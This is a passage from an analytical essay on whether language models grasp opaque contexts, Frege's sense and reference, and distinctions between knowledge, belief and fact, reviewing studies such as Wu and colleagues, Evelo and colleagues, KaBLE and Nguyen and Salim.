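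Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, connected this work to opaque contexts, which they define by meaning: two expressions that mean the same on their own produce sentences that mean different things. Their example is "Lois Lane believes ... is a hero", completed with "Superman" or with his other name, "Clark Kent". Wu and colleagues proved that a language with such contexts cannot be strongly transparent if it is compositional, meaning that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

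1. Suppose the language is strongly transparent. Then "Superman" and "Clark Kent" mean the same in the sentence about Lois as they do on their own.
2. They mean the same on their own, so they also mean the same in the sentence.
3. The words around them have fixed meanings too, whichever name appears.
4. The two sentences therefore combine the same meanings in the same way, so by compositionality they mean the same.
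5. But the context is opaque, so they do not mean the same.

The proof treats an expression's meaning as normally its extension, and as its intension after a word like "believes", which is close to Frege's account of indirect speech. If descriptions always meant their intensions, "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" would differ in meaning even on their own, and the proof would not apply to them. The theorem also does not imply that models can't learn opaque contexts, because Merrill and colleagues had shown that strong transparency is enough for learning, not that it is necessary.

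Wu and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial language of true and false formulas. A model built like GPT-2 learned to represent truth values so well that a simple classifier could predict with 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas had the same value. When they changed the language so that some symbols affected the values of others, accuracy fell to 79.9%. This was still far above chance, so context-dependence made learning harder but not impossible.

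For English, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which belong to model families from 2018 and 2019. They labelled pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" as different in meaning, and pairs such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" as equivalent. They kept only facts that the model could complete correctly. A classifier using the models' internal numbers scored 100%, but it could do this just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of sentence with "and", so that every example contained both kinds of verb and the label depended only on where the description replaced the name. Accuracy fell to chance, at about 50% for GPT-2 and 51% for BERT. The classifier tended to label pairs equivalent, as Saba would predict.

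Wu and colleagues then trained the models themselves on the task. Both models still performed at chance with up to 10,000 examples, but reached nearly 100% with enough examples. The researchers warn that the models may have found some unknown shortcut. Still, this training did not change the architecture, so the earlier failure is not evidence that the architecture was the cause. The labels also assume the de dicto reading throughout, but "She wants to meet the first person in space" can be true de re of someone who knows Gagarin only as a neighbour. The researchers suspected that people without training would also judge such pairs equivalent, though they did not test this. If so, answering "yes" to one of Saba's questions would not distinguish models from people.

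### Scoring sense and reference separately

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tests both sides of Frege's distinction, sense and reference, on the same phrases. In its Personal Relation Task, a model reads a list of who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child in a group of six people, then gets a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" In the reference task, the model has to name the person, here Felicia. In the sense task, it has to write the formula friend(parent(amber)), which records how the phrase picks her out.

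A model might be able to do the sense task in English by little more than rearranging words. Evelo and colleagues therefore added an abstract version, in which arbitrary letters stand for the people and relations in the answer. The same formula might then be written x(k(h)), so the model has to look up each letter.

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 from Meta, each answered 1,280 questions. They averaged 95.0% on sense and 79.8% on reference. The difference was larger in the abstract version, at about 93% against 66%, so copying English words does not explain the gap. The 32 people in the final human sample did better on reference (82.8%) than on sense (71.1%).

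These overall averages are not quite comparable, because the people answered only the shortest questions. On questions of that length, the models averaged about 96% on sense and 90% on reference, so the gap was smaller but in the same direction. People's low score on sense came mostly from the abstract version, where they got 53%, compared with about 89% in English. This suggests that much of their difficulty was with the notation.

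The models did better on sense than on reference, the opposite of what we would expect if they had access only to what expressions refer to. Evelo and colleagues suggest that training on text makes models good at translating between notations but gives them little practice in connecting words with things.

A model could write a correct formula for the sense of each description and still wrongly swap the descriptions in an opaque context. Suppose that "Amber's friend" and "Bryan's enemy" both refer to Christina. A model that writes friend(amber) for one and enemy(bryan) for the other has kept the two descriptions apart in its output, which, by Saba's argument, a network cannot do. But writing these formulas does not require judging whether "Dana thinks that Amber's friend is rich" implies "Dana thinks that Bryan's enemy is rich". That judgement requires recognising that the first sentence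 reports Dana's view, considering that Dana may not know both facts about Christina, and allowing for the de re reading.

No published study appears to have directly tested substitution in opaque contexts on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, Baryshnikov (2025) describes contexts of belief, desire and knowledge as a particular challenge for language models, but calls the paper "a kind of sketch". Saba's results come from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is unknown how often current models would accept swapping "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain".

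## What Devon knows about Olga: tests of knowledge and belief

Saba also tested what models infer about people's knowledge. In the main case, from May 2024, Olga is a client, and Devon knows that every client is a student. Saba asked several LLMs what Devon knows, and they answered that Devon knows Olga is a student. He called this clearly wrong, because the puzzle doesn't include the premise that Devon knows Olga is a client.

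He is right, and the standard logic of knowledge shows why. Write p for "Olga is a client", q for "Olga is a student" and K(p) for "Devon knows that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives two principles that matter here:

- If K(p → q), then if K(p), K(q). Someone who knows an implication and knows its "if" part also knows its "then" part.
- If K(p), then p. Whatever someone knows is true.

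The puzzle supplies K(p → q) and p. By the second principle, p → q is true, and with p it implies q, so Olga is a student. But K(q) would require K(p), and the puzzle supplies only p.

A small model shows that K(q) cannot be derived in some other way. Suppose Devon's information leaves two situations open. In the actual one, Olga is both a client and a student, and in the other she is neither. Devon knows whatever is true in both. The implication p → q is true in both (in the second because its "if" part is false), so Devon knows it. But q is false in the second situation, so Devon does not know that Olga is a student. The first principle even assumes more of Devon than is true of real people, who often fail to draw conclusions from what they know.

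### An error without a swap

Here the models credited Devon with a fact that only the reader had been given, which is a different error from swapping two descriptions of the same thing. Saba lists knowledge and belief separately from intension in both of his 2024 papers, although he blames the "purely extensional and statistical nature" of LLMs for every kind of failure.

Since a sentence's extension is its truth value, a purely extensional system could replace any true sentence after "Devon knows that" with any other. It would conclude that Devon knows Olga is a student, but also that Devon knows the boiling point of mercury and every other truth. Saba reports nothing like the second conclusion. The models picked out the one new fact that the puzzle supports, which suggests that they reasoned correctly about Olga and then lost track of who had the information.

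*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines a similar mistake by testing whether a model playing a character uses information the character can't have, such as the content of a remark in a language the character doesn't speak. In an exploratory comparison across four models, adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem by about 40 percentage points. If Devon's case is an error of this kind, it may depend heavily on how the question is asked.

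Saba's wording was probably misleading. After stating that Olga is a client, he asked "Then what does Devon know?", and "then" suggests that the new fact added to Devon's knowledge. As in his substitution tests, he included no control, such as a version in which someone tells Devon that Olga is a client.

### Knowing a fact and knowing a person

In July 2024, Saba published more tests like this. In one, which has the same form as Devon's case, John knows the rules about interns and Mary is an intern, but John may not know that she is. The verdict is sound for the same reason.

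Saba's objection is also logically sound in the case of Stavros, whom John knows well. John need not know every true fact about Stavros, including his election as mayor of Athens. But the model's conclusion that John does know this is a reasonable guess, because people who know a mayor well usually know that he is the mayor. A test of this kind has to make clear whether the model should say what must be true or what is probably true. Saba correctly raises the same objection about Carlos, who knows Sofia but may not know a particular fact about her background.

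In the Sara and Galileo example, Sara believes everything Galileo says, and the model inferred that she knows Mars rotates on its axis. Saba objects that she would at most believe it. He is right, because people can believe false things and nothing in the text shows that Sara's belief is knowledge.

Saba's other objection is weaker. He says that Sara may not know that Mars is "the red planet", and that this alone rules out even the conclusion that she believes Mars rotates. That is true only de dicto, because if Sara believes that the red planet rotates, then de re she believes it of Mars, whatever she calls it. Saba also overlooks a gap like Devon's. If "believes everything Galileo says" means that Sara trusts Galileo, she will believe a particular statement only if she has heard about it.

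Saba's verdict on Maria is the most doubtful. John knows Maria, who is a talented dancer, and the model concluded that John knows a talented dancer. Saba rejects this because nobody said that John knows she dances. But "know" has two meanings, and many languages use a different verb for each. Spanish has *saber* for knowing a fact and *conocer* for knowing a person, and German has *wissen* and *kennen*. English uses the same verb for both, but a single use of it can't have both meanings at once. "Jane knows that the Yankees won, and Tim, too" can't mean that Jane also knows Tim.

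The example about Jane comes from Benton's *Epistemology Personalized*, which argues that the two kinds of knowledge also behave differently under substitution. If Mark knows Sue personally, and Sue is the department chair, then Mark knows the department chair, even if he doesn't know that she holds the post. But he can know who Sue is without knowing who the department chair is.

By the same reasoning, John knows a talented dancer. The two claims that Saba runs together are:

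- There is a talented dancer whom John knows.
- John knows that there is a talented dancer whom he knows.

The model's sentence ordinarily means the first, which follows from the text, while Saba denies the second, which does not. He writes that we can't conclude that John "(is aware that he actually)" knows a dancer, but the words in parentheses are missing from the model's sentence. In a similar case, John knows Clara, a cellist who is also a talented teacher, and Saba says John should not confirm that he knows any talented teachers. Saba may be right about what John would say if asked, but John does know a talented teacher.

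### True and false beliefs in KaBLE

Saba's cases are too few to show how often models confuse knowledge, belief and fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test, KaBLE, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. It uses both true and false statements. In some tasks the model must judge whether a statement is true, and in others whether somebody believes or knows it. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. In another, the question is about a third person's belief.

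Suzgun and colleagues ran the 2024 version on 15 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models averaged 80.7% on third-person belief tasks but 54.4% on first-person ones.

The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), divides them into those released before GPT-4o in May 2024 and those released from then on. When checking facts, the newer models were 91.1% accurate on true statements and 91.5% on false ones. Yet they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false than if it was true, and the older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate if it was false, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

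The first-person result supports Saba less than it first appears to. The models seem to let the truth value of X decide a question about belief, but a purely extensional system would correctly answer yes, because X has the same extension in "I believe that X" as in "Do I believe that X?" Its mistake would be to conclude that a user who believes one false statement believes all of them. An inability to represent belief would also affect reports about Mary as much as reports about the user, but the newer models have little trouble with reports about Mary.

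Suzgun and colleagues suggest instead that training favours correcting false statements. That would explain the difference between the first and third person, since a user who says something false may need correcting, but there is less reason to correct Mary, who isn't part of the conversation.

### The habit of checking facts

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten models whose weights anyone can download. They kept KaBLE's first-person question, with 500 true and 500 false statements, but also tried 17 other expressions in place of "believe".

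Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. With "believe", it was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. A habit of correcting users would produce this reversal, because a user who doubts a true statement is mistaken.

Nguyen and Salim also sorted a sample of the models' written reasoning. About 43% of the answers checked whether the statement was true. When it was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To find out whether checking facts caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that either required it or told the model that it was not its job. Average accuracy on false statements changed as follows:

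| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One sentence in the prompt can't change a network's architecture, so most of these errors must have another cause. But the experiment has a weakness that mirrors the one in Saba's substitution tests. The right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim varied the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes".

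A further experiment partly addresses this. Attention lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text, and the researchers weakened it between the answer and the statement X. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the user's false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Accuracy on the question "Is it true that X?", where the right answer was no, fell only from 83% to 80%, so the improvement did not come simply from answering yes more often. Of the other nine models, one got worse and the rest improved little.

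The models also differed widely. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while one of the newer Qwen 3.5 models acknowledged only 33%. That Qwen model reached 96% when told not to check facts. All of the models are neural networks, so a limit common to all neural networks can't explain these differences. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, and no published retest of KaBLE appears to cover the closed models of 2026.

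### False beliefs and newer models

KaBLE's belief questions require a model only to acknowledge what the user has just said. Devon's case requires more, because the model must work out what Devon has not been told. The false-belief test from developmental psychology is a closer match. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. A model that treats every fact in the story as known to everyone would choose the box, just as the models Saba tested answered as if Devon knew that Olga was a client.

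*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used false-belief tasks that a model had to solve by planning and acting instead of just answering questions. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 79 points below GPT-5.

Success on the classic test may overstate a model's ability, because the test is famous. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models' reasoning sometimes identifies the task as a classic false-belief test, so they may be recalling the answer. Recall is less likely to be enough for a task that requires planning.

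Model size also seems to matter, though Saba claims it doesn't. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a study by Trott and colleagues (2026) that tested 41 open-weight models from five families. Larger models were more sensitive to what a story implies about a character's knowledge.

Current models still make many mistakes about belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) tested four frontier models on stories in which characters' beliefs change, asking for direct answers. The models averaged 73.5% on questions about what one character believes, the level of Devon's case. Accuracy fell to 20.0% on fourth-order questions, which involve a belief about a belief about a belief about a belief. In a small pilot, people answered only about 9% of fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, though unlike the models, they could not reread the story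 while answering.
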